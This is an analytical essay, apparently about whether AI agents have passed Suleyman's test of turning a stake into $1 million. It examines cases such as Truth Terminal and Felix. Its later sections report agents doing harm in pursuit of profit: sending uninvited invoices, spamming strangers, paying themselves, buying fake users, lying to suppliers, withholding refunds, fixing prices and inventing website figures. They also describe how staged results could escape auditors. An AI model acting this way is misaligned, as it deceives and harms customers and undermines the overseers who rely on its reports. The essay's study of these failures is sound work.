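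The grant did help indirectly. According to The Information, Andreessen's posts drew attention to the bot, and then someone created the coin as a tribute to it. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) add in *Truth Terminal* that the grant sparked the bot's ambition to have its own token. So the stake helped mainly by bringing publicity, and who gave it probably mattered most.

The gifts could reasonably be counted as earnings. Traders often give tokens to a public figure in the hope of an endorsement that will raise the price, so the tokens could be seen as a fee, much like the fees celebrities earn for endorsements. But nobody had agreed on a fee, and the bot's wealth then depended on the price other speculators would pay. GOAT's market value passed $1 billion within about a month and had settled at around $80 million by October 2025. A holding worth $1 million at the peak would have shrunk to about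 $80,000, less than the stake in Suleyman's test.

Ayrey approves every post the bot makes and chooses among several candidate replies, because he thinks full autonomy would be irresponsible. Before the bot endorsed GOAT, he repeatedly asked it what it thought of the coin, and he says that practically every answer was in favor. The Information reports that he did not prompt the bot to promote the coin. These accounts are compatible, and they suggest that the endorsement came from the model. However, IQ.wiki quotes a post in which Ayrey said that he managed the wallet himself.

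The wallet is public, so outsiders can check its balance. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported that it held more than $500,000 about a week after the endorsement. Later totals are less clear. Walker gives a peak of about $50 million for the wallet and, elsewhere in the same article, over $66 million for the bot's holdings, and warns that many details of the project are hard to confirm. Ayrey also hired a team, whose pay would count as a cost when calculating profit.

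### The same windfall again

Another AI agent, Lobstar Wilde, received the same kind of windfall in 2026. On 20 February its owner, Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a memecoin with the bot's name, directed the fees to its wallet, and gave it 5 percent of the coins.

Soon afterwards, a user on X told the bot that his uncle had tetanus "because of a lobster like you" and asked for 4 units of the cryptocurrency SOL to pay for treatment. The bot tried to send him a small tip but instead sent its entire holding of the memecoin. ForkLog values the transfer at about $250,000 and SolanaFloor at about $441,000, between five and nine times the original stake.

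The agent that accidentally gave away a fortune was not a skilled investor, yet it had become rich on paper in much the same way as Truth Terminal. This suggests that the gifts reflect a habit among memecoin traders more than any ability of the bots. Most bots don't receive such gifts. Very few of the thousands of agents on the Virtuals platform became famous, and people who cite Truth Terminal rarely mention the others.

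### Tiny companies with huge sales

In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would make possible a one-person company worth a billion dollars. In spring 2026 several media outlets said this had more or less happened, citing Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs with two employees. eMarketer's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* gives Medvi's revenue as $401 million in 2025, with $1.8 billion expected for 2026.

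These figures have better support than most. Drug Discovery and Development reports that Medvi showed its financial records to the New York Times, which checked revenue and profits. But the $1.8 billion is projected sales, while "billion-dollar company" usually refers to a company's value. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* advises skepticism and finds the story less promising on closer inspection.

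The head count is misleading too. Medvi handles the marketing and the website, while other firms supply the doctors, prescriptions, pharmacies and shipping. Dividing the expected sales by two employees gives $900 million each, but that figure is weak evidence about AI because other companies employ most of the workers. The founder, Matthew Gallagher, used ChatGPT, Claude and several other AI tools to build the company, but he ran it. Medvi shows how much a person can sell with AI and contractors, and it isn't an attempt at an earning milestone.

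Medvi might also fail to meet the "legally" condition in Suleyman's 2026 wording. Six weeks before the Times profile, the US Food and Drug Administration sent Medvi a warning letter for misbranding the drugs that brought in its revenue. A warning letter is not a court ruling, so anyone judging the test would have to decide whether to wait for one.

### Polsia

Polsia sells an AI "co-founder" that is supposed to build a customer's product, advertise it, answer support requests and send a nightly report. Its founder also presents Polsia itself as an example of a company run by AI. In March 2026 he announced a revenue run rate of $4.5 million with himself as the only employee, according to *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026). Garfinkle calls him Ben Broca, while other sources call him Ben Cera. By the time he announced a $30 million investment, he was claiming almost $10 million, according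 to *Polsia* (Chowdhry).

A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $10 million means roughly $833,000 in a month. The company may never earn the full $10 million if customers keep leaving. In *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, Cera told Warner that about half leave in their first month, and that many of those only wanted to look around. He also said that some revenue, such as domain name sales, doesn't recur. Zero ARR's *$30M for AISLOP*, a hostile site by anonymous critics, puts the recurring part at $4.6 million, based on Polsia's public data feed.

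Polsia has probably sold more than $1 million of services, if its founder's figures are roughly right. But the founder started with investors behind him, chose the business himself, and has an outside law firm and an infrastructure company working for him. He told Garfinkle that working alone had become "almost like an odd performance". The revenue figures rest largely on his word, and they don't show whether Polsia has made a profit.

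Polsia's customers provide better evidence, because each of their companies is a small attempt to have an AI earn money. According to a commentary by Mentat, the founder conceded that the most successful of about 8,800 such businesses had made about $4,000 in total, and he declined to show his payment dashboard. The commentary also gives the cost of running one more company as about $50 a month.

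Gambling would have produced more big winners than that. A person who makes fair bets with $50 has up to a 1.25 percent chance of reaching $4,000, so 8,800 gamblers who each played for that sum should include about 110 winners. The comparison is harsh, since many customers never seriously tried to run a business and most of the companies were only months old. Cera replied to Warner that fewer than 10 percent of stores on the shopping platform Shopify are profitable, and that three companies he built himself in 2025 earned nothing. That is a fair defense of the customers, but it doesn't support the claim that the AI can build a profitable company by itself.

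### Felix

The strongest case is Felix, an agent owned by Nat Eliason, a writer and hobby programmer. It runs on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through a user's accounts for long periods. In early 2026 Eliason rewrote the agent's instructions to put it in charge of a company with no human employees, and told it to make a million dollars. He describes the arrangement in Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026).

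Eliason first asked the agent, Felix, to create a product overnight that people could buy the next day. Felix chose to write a guide to setting up an AI agent, built a website for it and connected a payment system. Eliason says the choice of product was "pretty much all him [Felix]". Eliason only had to supply the payment keys in the morning. The guide sold for $29 and brought in about $41,000 in its first month, from roughly 1,400 sales. Felix then opened Claw Mart, a marketplace for instruction files that other agents can use, and began building custom agents for businesses.

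By late March, total sales were $177,417, according to the agent's own breakdown in The Next New Thing.

| Source of revenue | Lifetime total |
|---|---|
| Felix's own products on Claw Mart | $80,991 |
| The guide and related products | $76,444 |
| Claw Mart's fees from other sellers | $19,512 |
| Polylogue, another product | $470 |

Other totals for Felix are higher, but they include cryptocurrency. OpenClaw Report gives about $195,000 for early March, of which $94,973 was in ether. The list of products has no entry for this. Eliason told Bankless that someone else had launched a token for Felix and assigned the fees to him, so much of the ether probably came from people trading that token. This would be Truth Terminal's kind of income again, and it seems right to leave it out. (Eliason himself says that a company whose only income comes from pumping a coin isn't a real business.)

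Costs reduce the profit only slightly. OpenClaw Report puts them at about $1,500 a month, including two $200 subscriptions to Claude. A subscription can be far cheaper than paying for each use of the model, but even at ten times the reported cost, two months would have cost $30,000 and left a large profit. The accounts are also unusually open. Felix publishes a live dashboard, and OpenClaw Report says that TrustMRR, a revenue-checking service, has verified the numbers.

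It is less clear how much Eliason contributes. Felix can reject his ideas. When he proposed buying a vending machine for it to run, Felix objected that this could cost up to $10,000 and that its existing products had better margins. That sensible answer is some evidence of judgment. But Eliason sends Felix long voice notes about problems and strategy, reviews its original posts on X, and discussed with it which products to build or drop. He also spent weeks improving its memory before the company existed.

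Eliason's largest contribution was probably an audience. Before Felix had anything to sell, his articles about the agent were getting hundreds of thousands of views. After he appeared on a podcast, Felix received so many orders and emails that it began to miss some, and the two of them set up two more agents to handle support and sales. The accounts don't include any of this publicity as an expense. In MMM-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 spent $156 for every sale it made. At that rate, the guide's first 1,400 buyers would have cost about $220,000, more than five times what they paid. The comparison is rough because the products are different, but it suggests that Felix would have lost money if it had needed to pay for publicity.

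Most of those customers wanted an agent like Felix. OpenClaw Report compares the business to selling shovels in a gold rush, and asks whether an agent could sell something other than AI to people who aren't already enthusiastic about it. Eliason's experience suggests this would be difficult. He thought custom agents were the biggest opportunity, but found that the agent began to reach its limits when managing the sales process.

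### Attempts without an audience

People have been giving AI small stakes since at least March 2023, when the writer Jackson Fall told GPT-4 to act as an "entrepreneurial AI" with a budget of $100. The experiment became known as HustleGPT, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The model's plan was for Fall to buy a cheap domain name and set up a website about eco-friendly products that would earn commissions on links to online shops. Fall had to carry out the plan himself, so this was the easier test that Hackaday's commenter had warned about, in which a human follows an AI's instructions.

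Newer agents can do the work themselves. The clearest recent experiment is Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, which began around the end of September 2026. A human opened the accounts and gave an agent called Tally a prepaid card with $100. Tally then had 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue without spam, fake reviews or pretending to be human. This test is close to Manifold's $10,000 question, and announcing it in advance protects it against selective reporting. Tally had not spent any of the $100 after two days of work, so the owner was presumably paying for the model separately.

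Tally sold a $39 guide to running an agent, almost the same product as Felix's. It needed 257 sales. At the 4 percent conversion rate typical of businesses run by people, that would have taken about 6,400 visitors. By the evening of the second day, 24 people had visited and none had bought the guide. The 60 days should have ended in late November, but the outcome is unclear.

Tally's log mentions another AI that sold similar kits and showed no revenue after about 200 days. *Day 10*, by Jarvis, describes a third such agent, whose goal was to make $500 in 60 days. Its 58,000-word guide to building a business with an AI agent, priced at $97, had sold no copies after ten days. The guides may differ in quality, but the most obvious difference between these agents and Felix is that hundreds of thousands of people had already read about Felix's owner.

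Other attempts have gone little better:

- The agent in *I gave my AI agent a single instruction* was supposed to earn $100 by selling developer tools, and had $54 after 68 days.
- An agent with a $50 budget, featured in Product Hunt's *The Experiment Log*, made ten listings in 48 hours and had no revenue.
- AgentForge, in *Day 2/90*, reports costs of $300 a month and no revenue on its second day. Its operator planned to shut it down if it wasn't earning $300 a month within 90 days.

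Most of these figures come from the first days of an experiment, when many human businesses would also have sold nothing. The 68-day result is more informative. The agent ran around the clock without crashing and, according to its log, fell short because it didn't turn readers into buyers.

Public logs aren't always reliable either. Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026) discloses that an agent had filled the project's website with invented figures, including 847 members and $4,720 in monthly revenue, and three testimonials from people who don't exist. The real revenue was zero. The project removed the false claims and explained what had happened, but a less honest owner could have left them up, so an agent's own website is weak evidence unless an outsider can see the payments.

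### Which clauses do they fail?

The two earning milestones most relevant to these cases are Suleyman's test and Manifold's $10,000 question.

| Case | Largest figure | Why it fails Suleyman's test | Why it fails the $10,000 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Over $66 million on paper | It received gifts and ran no business | Stake too large; Ayrey approved every post; gifts may not count |
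| Medvi | $401 million in sales in 2025 | People ran the company | People ran the company |
| Polsia | Run rate of almost $10 million | A person ran it with investors' money; profit unproven | Stake too large; a person ran it |
| Felix | $177,417 in product sales | Less than a fifth of the target | Costs above $100 from the start; Eliason helped direct it |
| Running Unattended | $0 after two days | Its target was only $10,000 | No sales by then; the stake doesn't seem to cover the model |

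On a very literal reading, Truth Terminal comes closest to meeting Suleyman's 2026 wording. It started with $50,000, half the stake, its wallet passed $1 million within a few months, and receiving tokens as gifts is presumably legal. But even on that reading, the agent has to "take" the money and "turn it into" more, and the gifts didn't come from investing or spending the $50,000.

Felix comes much closer to the purpose of the test, because it made products and sold them to strangers at a profit. It made more than 17 times the smaller target. The stake is a fairly minor obstacle to counting this as a pass, since the guide sold so quickly that a short loan would have covered the first bills. Eliason's help is a bigger obstacle, because the question rules out direct human intervention. His sales figures are also from 2026, which may be too late for a deadline of "by 2026".

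A fairer trial would give the same agent $100 and have it sell under a pseudonym, with no posts from its owner. If it still earned $10,000 after paying for its model, it would have a good claim to the smaller milestone.

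## What goes wrong when profit becomes the target?

AI agents told to make money have spammed strangers, billed people for work nobody had ordered, and lied to suppliers and customers, often without earning any more. An agent might therefore reach an earnings milestone in ways that reveal little about the ability Suleyman wanted to detect, while deceiving people who never agreed to take part in a test.

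### Goodhart's law

Profit is a proxy for the ability to get things done, and proxies tend to fail once people or systems aim at them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

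Regressional failure occurs because profit depends on luck as well as skill, so picking the most profitable AI also means picking a lucky one. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the differences in profit among a hundred AI shopkeepers, and both follow a bell curve. If one shopkeeper earned $10,000 more than average, probably only about $5,000 of the difference is due to skill.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, choosing high scorers still helps, but less than it seems to. But if huge errors are common enough compared with huge values of the goal, a higher score among the very top scorers goes with a worse result on the goal itself. Profit from speculation may well behave this way, since a few gamblers win enormous sums.

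Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the normal range stops holding outside it. A shop that earns 10 percent a year is probably better run than one that earns 5 percent. But nobody has checked whether this holds for growth as extreme as tenfold in six months. For a shop that grows that fast, fraud or a lucky gamble may be a more likely explanation than excellent management.

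In causal failure, someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for. Good apps have many users, but paying people to install an app doesn't make it good. The crudest version is to set the number directly. A teacher can do this by altering grades, and an owner could do it by quietly depositing $900,000 in the AI's account.

Adversarial failure involves someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A prize for the first AI to make $1 million could attract entrants who find it easier to fake a success than to achieve one.

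The AI itself can also be the adversary and deliberately manipulate its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models that learn from an imperfect score, treats this as unlikely in its experiments because its models were not capable enough, but by the summer of 2026 an agent was writing plans to do it.

### One app and 24 hours

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent named Saul that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company put Saul in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app already on sale, with 61 users. Saul had a Mac with administrator rights, an email address, $250 in a bank account and a virtual card with $100. Its instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

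Saul began sensibly. It reviewed the cash, revenue, users and subscriptions, found parts of the app to improve, and decided that its time was better spent on finding customers. But it could reach hardly any. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, where developers often promote new apps, and login errors hampered its attempts to buy advertising from Apple and Meta. It asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. He agreed, but a check for bots stopped Saul, so it asked him to post the message himself, which he also agreed to do.

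As the deadline approached, Saul spent $99.50 on a service that pays people to test apps, ordering 50 testers to raise the user count. It set up the campaign to encourage the testers to pay for the app, so the business would have been paying its own customers. It also sent a lot of email to people who had signed up to try early versions. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app, which could attract more users but not earn revenue.

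After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447. The agent's cash had fallen by $99.50, exactly what it paid for the testers, so the other $350 or so was presumably compute. Paying for testers was poor value even as a way of faking growth, because it added five users at about $20 each.

The instruction didn't specify whether growth meant users, revenue or profit, so the agent could pursue whichever of these it could still increase before time ran out. A precise target would have prevented that, but not what happened in the next trial.

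### Seven agents with $300 each

In the 72-hour trial, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a Mac, a bank account, an email address and a Stripe account for taking payments, and told them to "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together the agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, not counting compute. Their advertisements appeared 76 times, 11 real people visited their sites, and nobody bought anything. The only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself, a crude example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal failure.

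Qwen 3.8 set up CodeProbe, a service that checks publicly available software for problems, and emailed free reports to the software's owners. When it reached the limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then noticed that Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers. It wrote, "Let me pivot to a delivery mechanism I fully control", and sent 50 invoices of between $49 and $599, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. The agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that the recipients had already received a free report and that billing them for a deeper one was "a legitimate sales action".

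Grok 4.5 chose to rewrite résumés because "people pay for that pain point immediately". It collected about 780 email addresses from discussions on the technology forum Hacker News where people advertise that they are looking for work, including 373 from a single discussion. One job seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it also sent $81 of invoices through Stripe, writing that "this bypasses our email!"

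Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled every invoice. If the invoices had stood and one in ten of Qwen's recipients had paid by mistake, the agent would have taken in about $1,235, four times its stake, and would have been the clear winner in a test scored only on bank balance.

The word "legally" in Suleyman's 2026 wording would probably exclude that money, since US law prohibits deceptive business practices and a bill for work that nobody ordered or received looks like one. The emails are harder to judge because US law generally allows unsolicited commercial email that meets certain conditions, while Australian law requires consent. One campaign could therefore be legal for some recipients and illegal for others. Courts also take much longer than a few months to decide a case, so whoever judges the test would probably have no ruling to rely on.

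Bottleneck Labs is a start-up that benefits from attention, and a headline about $12,431 in fake invoices attracts it. The company also caused some of the obstacles. In the 24-hour trial, the system for issuing Saul's payment card didn't work, and the company admits it hadn't tested this properly. But it published the agents' full records from the 72-hour trial, so anyone can check the quotations. A more serious limitation is that each model seems to have had only one run, which may not have been typical.

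### Is the prompt to blame?

Daily News' *GPT 5.6 Sol Fails to Autonomously Run a Business in 24-Hour Experiment*, an unsigned digest, reports critics' view that the prompt forced Saul into spam and deception by pushing it to grow fast and spend all its capital within a day. "Forced" seems too strong, because Saul finished with 72 percent of its money, although it might have spent more if its cards had worked.

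The 72-hour trial is better evidence, because seven models received the same instruction and behaved very differently. Qwen sent 50 invoices. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages offering to repair web pages, got no replies and tried paying for exposure instead. Muse, Meta's model, went to sleep for more than 40 hours. The shared instruction can't explain these differences. It would also be an odd excuse for a person, since a new employee told to "make as much money as you can, starting now" would not usually take that as permission to bill strangers.

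GPT-5.6 Sol also oversteps when nobody mentions money. OpenAI acknowledges that the model, in rare cases, takes actions its user hadn't asked for. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports the most frequent kind of misbehavior in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. Overstepping is probably much more common when the model faces a demand for money, a short deadline and a series of blocked routes. Measuring how much each contributes would require repeating the trial with the same obstacles and a gentler instruction.

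Charging agents for their own compute can add further pressure. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes agents from the start-up iLands that sent its writer half a dozen emails in two days, offering to do research because they needed income to buy more tokens. Koebler (2026) writes in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that the agents carry out useless tasks and then beg for money.

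Adding rules of conduct to the prompt can help. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cites a benchmark of AI managers in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behavior in all the models tested. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026) reproduces a message from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The agent said it had three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and not to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. None of them mentioned spam, and the agent set up its own mail server and emailed a well-known security expert who had never heard of it.

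### Refunds and cartels in Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench has produced the longest record of misconduct because Andon Labs has run so many models through it. In its published prompt, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took, according to Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it, Inc. reports. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. It falsely told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", and got a 40 percent price cut, according to Claude World. In the Arena, it persuaded all three rivals to fix prices, and bottled water went up to $3. It also raised its Kit Kat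 price by 75 percent when a rival ran short, which was ruthless but not dishonest.

Later Claude models have behaved better in some versions and worse in others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 had given up the lies about refunds and the pressure on competitors, and fixed prices less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reports that the deceptive negotiating was back. In other business simulations that the company runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. (If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten.)

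TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After breaking a truce with Kimi K3, it did not disclose this for a week, according to TechFeed. Breaking a deal to keep prices high is dishonest toward the rival but good for customers, so a count of broken promises is a crude measure of harm.

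It is not clear that any of this increases profit. Over six games in the Arena, Opus 5 gave customers $8.54 in refunds, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave them $655. The difference is about $108 a game, or roughly 1.5 percent of Opus 5's average final balance of about $7,000. Sol still won, with an average of about $7,400. Lying to suppliers probably increases profit more, because profit depends heavily on the price of stock. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, its more dishonest predecessor, but Andon Labs suspects that this was mainly because of its memory. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning, so its memory filled up more often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

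Opus 5 said it ignored refund requests because there was no clear penalty, and it was right about the lack of one. The simulation has an address for complaints to management, but every message sent there got the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody ever acted on any of them.

The models may also have misbehaved because they treated the simulation as a game. Andon Labs' researchers thought this partly explained Opus 4.6's conduct, and a model that cheats in a game won't necessarily cheat real customers. But good conduct in a simulated shop is also weak evidence of good conduct in a real one. GPT-5.6 Sol paid its refunds in the simulation, but it bought testers and spammed users when it had a real app to run.

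### Training a model to sell

In all these cases the profit target was in the prompt. A developer could also build the target into the model by training it on whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters.

A model wrote competing sales pitches for an electronics product from Amazon, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one that would make them buy. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They did this for 1,024 products and tested the result on 1,024 others. GPT-4o checked the pitches for misleading claims.

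| Model | Training method | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

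In the study's summary, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised deception by 5.7 percent, and the one that raised deception by 14 percent had a gain of 5.9 points. The 14 percent rise amounts to only about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. It is also shaky, because GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and two of the three checks gave a deception rate of 2.54 percent both before and after training.

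The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and similar facts rather than life stories, and misleading pitches became more common in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. The clearest increase was for a Llama model that won 57.1 percent of its contests, whose share of misleading pitches rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent. But better selling and more deception don't always go together, since with the original customers Qwen became more misleading and hardly sold any better.

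One of the paper's examples shows how this happens. Before training, the model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After training, the model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", a detail that wasn't in the product description. A simulated customer can't touch the case or return it, so nothing in the training discourages inventing details that help sell it. The prompt had told the model to stay true to the description, another conduct rule it didn't fully follow.

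Real people also preferred the new pitches, choosing a trained Llama model's pitch over the original in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. But they never received the product. Actual buyers leave bad reviews and demand refunds, so training on real profit over many months might punish some lies that this experiment rewarded, though it would still reward lies that customers don't discover.

### Developers who want a high score

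AI companies use these benchmarks as advertising. When GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena, Sam Altman posted the result and stressed that GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics, according to Blockchain News' *GPT-5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena*. So developers have some reason to want honest wins, at least as long as someone reports how their models won.

Developers also have a reason to train for the test. Andon Labs publishes its prompt and explains how the simulation works, so a developer could build thousands of imitation vending machines and train a model on the profits. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this. A model trained that way might learn something about business in general, or it might mainly learn how this simulation responds to prices. We couldn't tell which from the score alone, but testing the model in a new simulation with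 different rules would help. Outside safeguards might not prevent this kind of training. OpenAI's training service refused El and Zou's election experiment as unsafe but accepted their sales experiment.

Real money is harder to train for, because real customers don't follow a published formula. It is easier to stage.

### Promoters who want a pass

An operator could fraudulently inflate an AI's profit with a short-term loan. Suppose the operator borrows $1 million for a few months, and friends use the money to buy downloads from the AI's shop. The shop records $1 million of sales at almost no cost, and the operator takes out the profit and repays the loan. With card fees of 3 percent, this costs about $30,000, plus interest and any tax due on the fake profit. That would be cheap publicity for a start-up about to raise $30 million from investors.

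Most promoters don't need to go that far, because they get attention before there are any results. According to Futurism, Jackson Fall's post about his HustleGPT experiment went viral, but the business later came to nothing.

An auditor could catch a staged pass by tracing who the customers were and where they got the money. Misconduct by the agent is harder to find, because the auditor also has to read through what the agent did. The seven agents in the 72-hour trial made 27,053 calls to their software tools, which would take about 75 hours to check at ten seconds each. Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen only after people complained about spam. Andon Labs looks for deception, scams and inappropriate emails at its real vending machines, according to its safety report, but it had only seven machines to watch in August 2025. Another AI could do most of the reading, but it would also make mistakes.

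Auditors can also disagree about the same model. According to TechFeed, five days before Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because the tests put the model in different situations.

The independence of auditors is also a problem. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. A company that opened its private records to an auditor of an earning milestone might well ask for the right to approve the auditor's report.

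### Canceling a pass

If an audit does find misconduct, the judge could void the result, but it isn't obvious what a voided run should count as. METR had this problem when it measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the answer depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an earning milestone, passes four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its pass rate is 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 40 percent if it counts as failure, and 57 percent if the judge leaves those three runs out. Counting them as failures seems best for a public milestone, since otherwise cheating carries no penalty. But the cheating may be the most important result for someone who wants to know how dangerous the agent is.

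Voiding results deters cheating only if auditors usually catch it. If an agent passes 5 percent of the time when honest and 20 percent of the time when cheating, auditors have to catch more than three-quarters of the cheating to make honesty the better strategy.

Preventing harmful decisions is safer than punishing them afterwards, and TechRepublic recommends that a human review price changes, refusals of refunds and claims made to suppliers above a certain value. Such a review would have stopped Qwen's invoices. But each decision a human reviews makes the trial a weaker test of what the AI can do alone. Suleyman's essay allowed some of this weakening by letting people approve the agent's plans.

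Very strict rules create the opposite problem. An agent that may not email strangers, make an unverified claim or accept a website's terms of service can comply by doing nothing. If the judge ranks agents by profit, as in Make Me a Million-Bench, an agent that does very little can win. In the 72-hour trial, an agent that slept the whole time would have won by keeping its $300, because the others spent theirs for no return.

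A fixed target like Suleyman's removes this reward, but it gives agents a reason to gamble. A contest could require a minimum number of sales so that idle agents don't win, but then an agent that can't find customers has a reason to buy some, as Saul did.

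## How have the forecasts fared?

No AI has publicly passed Suleyman's test, so the forecasters who gave it a low probability have done best so far. Over the same period, however, most forecasts about AI in general underestimated its progress.

### Suleyman's own dates

Suleyman wrote in July 2023 that AI could pass the test in as little as two years. In July 2025, agents were still far from passing. By August, Andon Labs' seven real vending machines had made total sales of only about $14,000, or 1.4 percent of $1 million.

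This doesn't quite refute him, because "as little as" gives the earliest date he could imagine, not the one he expected. The phrase fits a 50 percent chance by 2025 as well as a 5 percent chance. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* attributes a firmer prediction to him, that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. The best match is probably Felix, the agent that wrote a guide overnight and began selling it in early 2026. If Felix counts despite the help and publicity its owner gave it, that prediction came true less than a year late.

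Boys Who Cried AI's *Mustafa Suleyman*, an entry in an online log of AI predictions, gives a later deadline of 2028. It quotes Suleyman as expecting a pass "in the next five years" and credits *The Coming Wave* without a page number, so the date deserves little weight until someone traces the quotation. In January 2026, Suleyman still called the test a milestone he was watching for.

### A flat line on Metaculus

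The Metaculus question runs until January 1, 2030, so nobody can score it yet. Its community prediction has barely moved.

| Date | Community prediction | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2024 | 16.3% | 3% to 30% | 57 |
| October 20, 2024 | 13% | – | 57 |
| July 2025 | 17.8% | 8% to 61% | 58 |
| September 2025 | 12% | – | 62 |
| November 2025 | 13% | – | 64 |

Most of these changes are probably noise. The Metaculus forecast fell from 16.3 percent on October 8, 2024, to 13 percent on October 20, with the same number of forecasters. Truth Terminal was becoming a millionaire on paper during those days, so if anyone revised a forecast because of it, the effect was too small to see.

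The ranges normally cover the middle half of the forecasts, so in July 2025 about a quarter of the forecasts on Metaculus were at 61 percent or higher. The group's combined forecast was about one in six, but some members thought a pass more likely than not and others nearly ruled it out.

A forecast that stays at 13 percent implies a slight rise in optimism, because less time remains. A 13 percent chance in October 2024 works out at about 2.6 percent for each year left, while the 13 percent that Metaculus gave in November 2025 works out at about 3.3 percent. The November forecast is now more than a year old and predates Felix, the San Francisco shop and Make Me a Million-Bench, so forecasters may have changed their minds since.

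Forecasters expected AI to pass the Turing test and carry out blackmail well before it could run a shop this profitably. In September 2025, when the retail question stood at 12 percent, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85 percent, with 524 forecasters. It concerns a demanding version of the test, on which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet. In July 2025, forecasters had put the chance that someone would report a successful AI blackmail of more than $1,000 by the end of 2028 at 80 percent.

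### Scoring the two Manifold questions

The deadlines for both of Manifold's dated questions have passed. Nobody has published an account of an AI that would satisfy either question, so the correct answer to both is no. The scores here assume that the questions' creators resolved both as no.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

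Brier score = (f − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. In April 2025 the market *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* stood at 15 percent. The $10,000 question on Manifold stood at 11 percent in mid-December 2025, two weeks before its deadline. If the answer to both is no, these forecasts score 0.15² = 0.0225 and 0.11² = 0.0121.

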